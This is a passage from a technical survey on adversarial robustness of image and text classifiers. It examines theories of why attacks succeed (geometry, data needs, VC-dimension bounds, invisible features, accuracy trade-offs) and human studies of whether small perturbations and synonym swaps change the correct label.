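The result depends heavily on $U$, and photographs of dogs don't come close to filling the cube. A simpler version guarantees that vulnerable images exist if each class occupies more than a share $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$ of the cube. The longest change within the usual CIFAR-10 limit has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so each class would have to fill more than one part in 27,000 of the space of all possible images, almost all of which look like static. For the $\ell_\infty$ limit itself, the formula gives a negative probability at 8/255 even with $U = 1$, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues conclude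 that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions.

On the spheres themselves, Gilmer and colleagues' simpler network became a perfect classifier when it had an unlimited supply of training points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its method gives a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest number of examples. The method relies on the fact that two random points on a sphere of radius $r$ are almost always about $r\sqrt{2}$ apart. With radii of 1 and 1.3, the distance is about 1.41 between two inner points and 1.84 between two outer ones, and a small change to a point hardly affects these distances.

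For real digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contains 1% of MNIST images but whose average distance from an MNIST image is 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. A far more robust network with about the same error rate would therefore be geometrically possible.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional ReLU networks with random weights have adversarial examples, at any fixed depth and any width. These networks are therefore vulnerable before any training, but the proof doesn't establish how much of that vulnerability training can remove.

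### Too few examples

Training may also fail because robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this in 2018 for a very simple model. Each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g,$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown list of $d$ numbers, $g$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every entry, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The learner has to estimate $\theta$. An obvious way is to average $y_i x_i$ over the training examples and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

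Suppose $d = 10{,}000$, every entry of $\theta$ is 1, and $\sigma = 5$. With a single training example, each weight is 1 plus noise with standard deviation 5, so about 42% of the weights have the wrong sign. The classifier still does well because, over 10,000 entries, the signal adds up to 10,000 while the noise typically adds up to only about 2,600.

Now let an attacker change each entry by up to 0.5. The attacker can shift the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' sizes, and that sum includes all the noise in the weights. The shift comes to about 20,300, twice the signal. With ten training examples the noise in each weight falls to 1.6 and the shift to about 7,500, which is no longer enough:

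| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Worst-case accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.99% | about 0% |
| 4 | above 99.99% | 29% |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 99.5% |
| 25 | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |

A better learning algorithm can't remove the need for extra data. Schmidt and colleagues draw $\theta$ at random and set $\sigma$ in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, so that one example is enough for ordinary learning. They prove that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, no learning algorithm has an expected worst-case accuracy much above 50%. About $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples are enough, and both bounds hold up to a constant factor. The extra data needed therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values.

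How many extra examples robust learning needs depends heavily on the data. In the second model of "Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data", every input value is either $+1$ or $-1$. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of examples that a robust MNIST network needed. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

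There is good evidence that more training data improves robustness on real images too. On SVHN, accuracy under attack kept improving with more training data well after standard accuracy had levelled off. Later records for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 also came largely from training on extra photographs and generated images.

However, the Gaussian model is a poor guide to how much data would be enough. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, but the record network used about 6,000 times as many images as the original training set contains, and attacks still break a fifth of its answers. This isn't a clean test, because generated images are not as good as new photographs. Schmidt and colleagues also mention that their lower bound might be avoided if real images have less noise than the model, or if a learner has prior knowledge of what the classes look like, since the proof covers learners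 that must cope with most values of $\theta$.

### What the 2026 theorems prove

Two recent results seem to show the opposite, that robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning. In August, Montasser (2026) proved this in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* for cases where some classifier in the family has no worst-case errors. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved it independently in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* and gave the best possible bound for cases where no such classifier exists.

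Both results use the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination. For straight lines that divide a plane, it is three. If the VC dimension is $v$ and some member of the family is perfect, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's worst-case error rate after $m$ examples is at most

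$$C\,\frac{v + \log(1/\delta)}{m},$$

where $C$ is a fixed constant. This holds for any rule that defines the neighbourhoods, however large they are. Ordinary learning has the same bound up to the constant. The previous bound for robust learning, from 2019, could grow exponentially with $v$.

Researchers already knew of families with a VC dimension of 1 in which no method that must choose a single member can learn robustly. The methods in these proofs, by Montasser and by Hanneke and Shaeiri, instead train many classifiers on random parts of the data and take a majority vote at each input. Each classifier may fail somewhere in the neighbourhood of a new example, but the vote fails only if at least half of them are wrong about the same variant.

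Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof is a short counting argument. They leave out one of the $m$ examples and let the classifiers trained without it vote on its neighbourhood. If the vote is wrong on some variant, at least half of those classifiers get that variant wrong. Every classifier trained on the example gets the variant right, because training allows no errors anywhere in the neighbourhoods of the examples it uses.

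A classifier that fails on many such variants must therefore have been trained on a subset that contains none of the corresponding examples. If each example has an even chance of inclusion, a random subset leaves out $r$ particular examples with probability only $2^{-r}$. A family with VC dimension $v$ can also produce only a limited number of error patterns. Together, these facts limit the vote's failures to at most $60v$ of the left-out examples, however large $m$ is.

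This is consistent with the Gaussian result, because the new theorems compare the two kinds of learning on the hardest data for each family, while Schmidt and colleagues chose data on which ordinary learning is unusually easy. Linear classifiers with 10,000 inputs have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so bounds of this kind are in the many thousands of examples. In the table above, ordinary learning needed one example and robust learning about ten. That tenfold difference is real, but it involves far fewer examples than the theorems' bounds.

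For deep networks, the theorems give neither a useful guarantee nor a practical method:

- The VC dimension of a ReLU network is generally at least in proportion to its number of parameters. The record CIFAR-10 network has more parameters than it had training images, so the bound on its error rate would be above 100%.
- The training step has to find the classifier with the fewest worst-case errors on its examples. Adversarial training only approximates this step.
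- The number of classifiers in the vote depends on a second quantity, the dual VC dimension, which can be as high as $2^{v+1}-1$. Montasser proves that for some families, a learner that trains fewer classifiers than this can fail no matter how much data it has. The quantity is much smaller for many natural families, but even a few hundred copies of the record network would be extremely expensive.
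- If the best classifier in the family has a worst-case error rate of 20%, the guarantee is only that the vote will come close to 20%.

Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest trying the vote with adversarially trained networks to see whether it narrows the gap between training and test accuracy. The experiment is reasonable, but we can't predict its result from the theorems.

### Smooth functions need many parameters

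Networks may also be too small. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, published in 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke consider a model with $P$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples very closely. They show, under technical assumptions about the data and the model, that its output must change quickly in some places. Its Lipschitz constant has to be at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}}.$$

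Fitting the labels of $n$ training images takes roughly $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$, where $d$ is the number of values in each image. The nearest-class rule illustrates where the extra factor of $d$ could come from, since it is smooth and stores every value of every training image.

For the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 training images, $nd$ is about 154 million, which is less than the record network's 366 million parameters. With 300 million generated images, it is about 900 billion. But natural images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. If the effective number is 20, the two totals fall to 1 million and 6 billion. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether today's networks are large enough.

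It also gives only a necessary condition. A smooth fit to the training images can still misclassify new images, as the nearest-class rule does. The scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues is consistent with this. It predicts about 84% accuracy under attack for a network of unlimited size trained on unlimited images of today's quality.

### Patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data, whereas the explanations so far treat them as mistakes. Photographs of cats, for example, may share faint pixel patterns that people can't see but that predict the label well. A network trained only for accuracy would use these patterns, and an attacker can change them without changing anything a person would notice.

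Their main experiment relabels the training data:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training photograph, say of a cat.
2. Find a small change that makes an ordinary trained network answer "deer".
3. Label the altered photograph "deer" and add it to a new training set.
4. Train a new network on the altered photographs only, then test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. In one version every cat has the label "deer", every dog has the label "frog", and so on through the ten classes. A network that learned from what people see in the images would get every test photograph wrong. The new network classified 43.7% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers chose the new labels at random, it classified 63.3% correctly. The small changes to the cat images must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs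 of deer.

This is strong evidence that useful invisible patterns exist and that attacks exploit them. It fits the earlier finding that one adversarial example often fools several networks, since networks trained on similar data would pick up the same patterns. But it doesn't show that all adversarial examples work this way. In a reply published the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others. Networks trained on these examples learned almost nothing about ordinary photographs, so some adversarial examples seem to be plain mistakes.

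Salvatore and colleagues object that the explanation doesn't account for how robust networks differ from ordinary ones. In their measurements, robust networks not only ignore certain patterns but also confidently assign a much more compact set of images to each class. The researchers also see the explanation as giving up on making machine vision work like human vision. This second objection is about goals and doesn't count against the experiment.

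### When accuracy and robustness conflict

If invisible patterns help accuracy, a network that has to ignore them should be less accurate. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues built an artificial dataset where this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. One strong input equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, 95% of the time. The many weak inputs are each Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, shifted by a small amount $\eta$ in the direction of the label.

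With 3,071 weak inputs and $\eta = 0.054$, each weak input has the right sign only about 52% of the time, but their average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. An attacker who may change each input by $2\eta$, or about 0.11, can turn $+\eta$ into $-\eta$ for every weak input. The average then has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The same change has little effect on the strong input, so a classifier that uses only that input is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

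No classifier can combine the two advantages. If the strong input is right with probability $p$, any classifier with standard accuracy $1-\delta$ has a worst-case accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

At $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has a worst-case accuracy of at most 19%. To exceed 95% accuracy on unmodified examples, a classifier must follow the weak inputs when they disagree with the strong one. The attack creates this disagreement in 95% of cases, but the weak inputs then indicate the wrong class.

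Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this dataset overlap because Gaussian noise has no upper limit, whereas the classes in real image datasets are well separated. They conclude that the conflict is not inherent in image classification.

Their distance measurements can't establish that. If 50,000 examples from the artificial dataset were measured in the same way, the closest pair with different labels would be about 3.8 apart, because with so many noisy inputs, any two examples differ a lot in at least one of them. Two examples' neighbourhoods overlap only if the examples are within about 0.22 of each other. The dataset would therefore pass the test easily, even though the conflict between accuracy and robustness is built into it.

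The stronger evidence is that the measured loss in standard accuracy has become small. The record CIFAR-10 network is less than two points less accurate on standard images than a similar ordinary network, though the comparison may understate the gap. A conflict between robustness and standard accuracy helps to explain that gap, but not why attacks still turn a fifth of the network's answers wrong when its designers have already accepted lower accuracy.

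### The shape of what a network calls a cat

The newest explanation concerns the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, including those that look like nothing to a person. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues measured this set, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for the class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident that the image was, for example, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how widely the resulting images varied.

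Their main measure is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along direction $j$, it is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The ratio is exactly $k$ when the variance is equal in $k$ directions and zero in the rest. If one direction has a variance of 100 and the other 3,071 have a variance of 1, the ratio is about 769. It therefore measures how evenly the images spread out, which is not quite the same as counting dimensions. A second measure was based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours.

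| Images | Possible dimensions | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Confident images, ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Confident images, most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| Confident images, ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | above 130,000 | not given |
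| Confident images, CLIP | 150,528 | above 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

With CLIP, the set for "a photo of a bedroom" was about as large as the set for a string of random letters, and samples from both looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the "cat" set extends in almost every direction, it passes close to every photograph of a dog, so a short change is enough to enter it. They illustrate this by treating the set as an ellipsoid with $k$ dimensions in a space of $D$. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then about

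$$\frac{D-k}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{k/6} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is a typical radius. For CIFAR-10, they put it at about 500 when $k$ is small and about 50 when $k$ is close to 3,072.

The effect is in the right direction but too small. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, roughly four times the longest change the 8/255 limit allows. An attacker who keeps to that limit would usually fail to reach the ellipsoid, whereas attacks on ordinary networks nearly always succeed.

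The comparison of real networks, none of which was trained to have compact sets, is better evidence. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, those with higher worst-case accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional sets, and lower-dimensional sets tended to be farther from random noise. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend. In a network with 71.07% accuracy under attack, the classes with the lowest dimensions produced a few recognisable animals. Its deer set had a participation ratio of 80, its dog set 133 and its horse set 140.

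A correlation like this could arise in at least three ways. Compact sets could make a network robust, as Salvatore and colleagues believe. Adversarial training could produce both compact sets and robustness, without either causing the other. Or robustness could lower the measured dimension, which the method makes quite likely. The search starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. In a fragile network a tiny change is enough, so the final images are still almost pure noise, which varies nearly equally in all 3,072 directions. In a robust network the search has to change the images more, which gives them more structure. The measurement method therefore produces part of the link between dimension and distance.

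The 90% threshold also affects ordinary and robust networks differently. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about real photographs, but robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident about the CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly. A robust network's set may therefore exclude most real cats, and it could be smaller partly because the network is less confident.

Networks also seem able to become much more robust while the dimension stays high. One network in the study had 43.21% accuracy under attack, with participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. This suggests that dimension is not the main limit on robustness at that level, though it might still limit progress from 74% upwards.

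Researchers could separate these possibilities by training networks to have compact sets without showing them adversarial examples, and then attacking them. If worst-case accuracy rose well above zero, the case for a causal role would be much stronger. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that new training methods could reduce the dimension directly, but their evidence comes from comparing existing networks.

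## When the correct label changes inside the neighbourhood

The explanations so far assume that the model is at fault whenever an attack changes its answer. That is true only if every input in $N(x)$ has the same correct answer as $x$. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state this premise using a labelling oracle $\mathcal{O}$, an imaginary judge that knows the true label of any input:

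$$\mathcal{O}(x') = \mathcal{O}(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in N(x).$$

In experiments, a group of people serves as the oracle. The oracle may also decide that an input, such as a smudge that isn't any digit, has no label.

Suppose a share $q$ of the test examples have a variant in the neighbourhood whose correct label differs from the original. A classifier that always agrees with the oracle then scores at most $1 - q$, because its correct answers on those variants count as errors. A classifier with worst-case accuracy $W$ must disagree with the oracle on some variant of at least a share $W + q - 1$ of the examples. If $q$ is 10%, a classifier that scores 95% must make real mistakes on variants of at least 5% of the examples.

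### One word and one photograph

Replacing a word with a synonym can change the correct label even when it keeps the meaning, depending on the task. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. If the task is to classify passages as Modern or Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label. The same swap would not change the correct label of a film review.

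More often, the swaps change the meaning. The TextFooler attack, for example, turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, which counts as an error, although many readers would also call the new phrase negative.

Bartoldson and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse that AutoAttack altered within the usual limit of 8/255. People who saw the altered image disagreed with the label "horse", and it looks more like a dog. An attack can combine thousands of small changes into the features of another animal.

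The distances Yang and colleagues measured between classes don't rule this out, because they cover only images in the dataset, which doesn't include the doglike version of the horse.

### Three people and 2,629 photographs

AutoAttack found errors by the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their research team to classify the attacked and the original version of each of these images. The participants also rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

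The participants' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. GPT-4 got 44% of the attacked versions right.

The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The share of invalid images is different from the share of attacked images that people get wrong, which the paper puts at roughly 10%. That figure is based on an estimated average human accuracy of 90.46% over all 10,000 attacked images (an error rate of 9.54%).

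The published percentages are enough to work out how the two figures fit together:

| Attacked images | Number | Right, average person | Wrong, average person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged valid | 1,902 | about 1,574 | about 328 |
| Judged invalid | 727 | about 101 | about 626 |
| All that fooled the network | 2,629 | about 1,675 | about 954 |

The "roughly 10%" refers to the 954 errors. About a third were on valid images that one person got wrong but others recognised. People also guessed the right label for some invalid images.

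The average person was right on about 64% of the attacked versions. If the 25% drop is in percentage points, accuracy on the originals was about 89%, so these photographs were hard even without the attack. In that case, about 300 of the 954 errors would have occurred anyway, and the attack added about 650.

The 90.46% figure is also based on the untested assumption that people would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly. They would probably miss a few. More importantly, AutoAttack searched for images that fool the network. A search aimed at people might find label-changing variants of many more photographs, including some that the network classified correctly under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their figures don't represent how people would perform if the attack targeted them.

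For about 280 of the invalid images (39%), most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, so it is reasonable to say that the correct label has changed. The other 440 or so show nothing clearly, and it is more accurate to say that they no longer have a correct label.

The figure of 727 is a rough estimate because there were only three participants, all from the team that built the network. It is still good evidence that perturbations within the 8/255 limit can change the correct label.

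### How often do word swaps keep the label?

Morris and colleagues examined the output of two synonym attacks, TextFooler and the genetic attack that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018. They found that 38% of the altered texts contained new grammatical errors, such as "a grates, lanky flick". They also asked people whether each change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both below 4 ("agree").

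They then made TextFooler's rules stricter. A grammar checker had to approve each change, and the vectors representing the new word and sentence had to be much more similar to those of the originals. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

Stricter thresholds shrink the neighbourhood by excluding good swaps along with bad ones, so the results don't show that most of the original successes were invalid. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect, while removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than two points on every dataset. Even under the strict rules, replacing "film" with "films" in a review that begins "Skip the film" changed BERT's prediction from negative to positive, which is plainly an error.

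A preserved meaning is also a stricter requirement than a preserved label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested the label directly. They surveyed 378 people about texts of up to 50 words from film and business reviews, including the output of nine attacks. People gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts, but the attacks differed greatly:

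| Source of the replacement words | Attack | Correct labels from people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original texts) | – | 88.8% |
| Counter-fitted word vectors | TextFooler | 85.9% |
| Counter-fitted word vectors | Genetic attack of Jia and colleagues | 84.2% |
| WordNet, a dictionary database | PWWS | 74.8% |
| Suggestions from a language model | BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| Suggestions from a language model | BAE | 55.4% |
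| Suggestions from a language model | CLARE | 55.4% |

Of the three attacks not shown, two scored about 87% and one scored 63.5%, where guessing would give about 50%. Language models do badly here because words with opposite meanings can fit the same context. In "The film was a ___", "disaster" fits as well as "delight".

The two attacks that use counter-fitted vectors did not lower people's accuracy by a statistically significant amount. This supports the IMDB results of Jia and colleagues, whose rules use the same kind of vectors. However, each attack received only about 210 labels in this part of the survey, so a real drop of five points could easily have gone unnoticed. The version of the attack in the survey changed at most 20% of the words, while the rules in the 2019 paper have no such limit.

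Dictionaries have a different problem, since many words have several senses. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in news items. About 20% used a synonym for the right sense of the word, and 75% used one for another sense. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", but "I highly urge it" doesn't mean "I highly recommend it". People still labelled about three quarters of PWWS's altered reviews correctly, so many poor swaps evidently don't change the correct label.

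Other checks give very different results. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) reports that about 90% of the candidate texts for AdvGLUE, a widely used robustness benchmark, changed the meaning or divided the annotators. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), only 11% of the altered texts kept their meaning when scored manually. One swap turned a professional athlete into a "professional maid". By contrast, *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that people's accuracy on altered IMDB reviews was only 2% below their accuracy on the originals. Long reviews contain many statements of the same opinion, which probably helps readers identify it. The results vary too much for one figure to describe synonym attacks in general, so a model's score under one of them is hard to interpret without a human check of that attack.

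### Ignoring changes that matter

A model that learns to ignore small changes may also ignore one that alters the correct label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) calls this excessive invariance. The extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same answer, like the earlier one that labels every review positive.

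A more realistic case is a digit classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white. Schmidt and colleagues found that rounding makes it very robust on MNIST. But faint grey strokes can make a person see a 4 instead of a 1. Rounding erases these strokes if they are darker than the halfway point, so the classifier receives the same image for both digits.

Tramèr and colleagues tested trained networks for this error. Their program took an MNIST digit, found a similar training digit from another class, and moved the first towards the second within a fixed limit per pixel. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one:

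| Limit (scale from 0 to 1) | Label changed, program | Label changed, by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at a limit of 0.4. It agreed with people on 63% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificates are mathematically correct, since they prove that the network's answer doesn't change within the limit. But on most of the handmade digits the correct label did change, so keeping the same answer was a mistake. With $W = 0.87$ and $q = 0.88$, the formula at the start of this section implies real mistakes on at least 75% of examples.

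Robust training seems to make this error more common. Of the program's images at 0.4, 37 had changed people's labels. An ordinary network agreed with the new label on 51% of these, and an adversarially trained one on 16%. The sample is small, but in a series of networks, each trained with a larger limit than the last, agreement with people also fell as the limit rose.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found a similar effect in text. They used tasks in which the model compares two sentences, and tried to change the correct label by replacing one word with its opposite. For example, BERT gave almost the same answer, with 99.5% confidence, after "employers" became "employee" in a sentence about who was still driving. They compared three ways of training BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another:

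| Training | Standard accuracy | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| With random synonym swaps | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

An antonym attack succeeds if the model keeps its old answer. Balanced training moves BERT's internal representation of a sentence closer to those of its synonym versions and further from those of its antonym versions. It reduced both kinds of error, but lost more than half of the improvement on synonyms.

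The antonym error was already high in the ordinary model, and robust training added about six points, so robust training is not the main cause of the error. The antonym error rates are also somewhat too high in every row, because the researchers assumed that every antonym changed the label, and some don't.

### Small changes that mislead people

A small change that makes three researchers see a dog instead of a horse raises the question of how stable human vision is in general. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, 2023) used neural networks to look for image changes that would affect how people categorise what they see. They showed altered photographs to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine animal categories.

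Changes designed to fool an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but changes of the same size designed to fool an adversarially trained network were very effective. At a Euclidean length of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds gave similar results, so short exposure doesn't seem to be the main reason people's answers changed.

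These changes are small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, about 130, but large by the standards of robustness tests. A change of length 30, spread evenly over the picture, shifts each value by about 20 brightness steps, and the usual ImageNet limit is four. The study therefore doesn't show that the ImageNet test contains many invalid images.

Invalid images turn up in tests of robust networks partly because the attacker has to change features that people use too. Attacks on an ordinary network can exploit the invisible patterns described earlier, but a robust network ignores most of them.

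Whether these people were "fooled" depends on what the label means. If it names the object that was photographed, the correct label is still "horse" and the people are wrong. But if it describes what the picture shows, people's answers define the label, so it has changed. Robustness tests need the second meaning because a classifier receives only the picture.

### What testers can do about it

The simplest remedy is a smaller $\varepsilon$, which makes label changes rarer. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different correct label. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a classifier can get a perfect score only by mislabelling some of the changed inputs. Keeping $\varepsilon$ below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ avoids this, but the test then excludes larger changes that any person would ignore, such as a slight shift of the whole picture.

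Tramèr and colleagues show that no easy choice of distance avoids this. An ideal distance would put every input that shares $x$'s label closer to $x$ than any input with a different label. Such a distance would let us classify a new input perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing it is as hard as solving the original task.

A single limit also suits some examples better than others. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other, and suggested that testers choose limits carefully. A smaller limit can make the score meaningful, but even networks trained with limits below 0.1 were more prone to excessive invariance than ordinary ones.

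Human checks are more direct. Testers need to check only the adversarial examples that an attack finds, so they have less work as models improve. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* describes a process where automatic filters remove the worst candidates, then several people rate the rest from 1 to 5. A text goes into the benchmark only if everyone gives it a 4 or 5. This produces a reliable set of texts, but because the set is fixed, it no longer adapts to the model being scored.

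Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing from the test set the photographs that AutoAttack can make invalid. The record network scores 79.49% on the remaining 9,273. But a neighbourhood that contains an invalid adversarial example may also contain a valid one, so removing the photograph could hide a real failure. It would be better to reject the invalid image and keep searching, though people would then have to take part in the attack.

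The third option is to restrict the attack to valid inputs, which requires an automatic judge. The judge can also be wrong, and a search tends to find its errors. In an example from *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020), the attack changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The classifier detected the change in meaning, but the similarity model that was supposed to check the attack did not. The usual method would have counted this as the classifier's error. At any given strictness, Morris found errors in the classifiers more than twice as often as errors in the judge.

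Newer models are much better judges of text, but the attacks they assess still don't reliably preserve meaning. *LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o to assess five word-swap attacks on short film reviews. GPT-4o classified 91.5% of the original reviews correctly, but the attacks scored only 61% to 66% on its measure of whether the altered reviews kept their meaning.

For text, the most promising approach may be to set rules in advance that allow only changes that keep the correct label the same. People could check a list of synonyms for a given task, which they can't do for pixel changes, and every later test on that task could use the list. Combinations of synonym swaps would still need spot checks.

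### How much of the gap invalid labels explain

The record CIFAR-10 network is 26.3 points short of 100%, and invalid images account for at most 7.3 of those points. If attacks could use only valid images, its measured accuracy would be between 73.7%, if all 727 neighbourhoods also contain a valid error, and 81.0%, if none does. At least 19 points of the gap are therefore failures on pictures that people can recognise, including some that the network gets wrong without any attack.

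The study also suggests that a classifier that always agreed with people would score around 93% on this test. The true figure may be lower, because nobody has searched for variants of the other photographs that would change people's answers.

Invalid changes can't explain the text systems' errors on the original texts, so we can limit their share of the gap without a human study. Invalid changes account for at most six points of the 25-point gap for the certified IMDB network from 2019, and at most five points of the 29-point gap for the typo encoding of Jones and colleagues.

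Invalid labels account for even less of the error in ordinary models. The genetic attack overturned about nine in ten of an ordinary IMDB network's correct answers, while a version of the same attack lowered people's accuracy by less than five points. Ordinary image networks fail completely under changes that people hardly notice. Doubts about labels matter mainly for networks that are already fairly robust, and invalid labels will account for a larger share of the remaining errors as scores rise.
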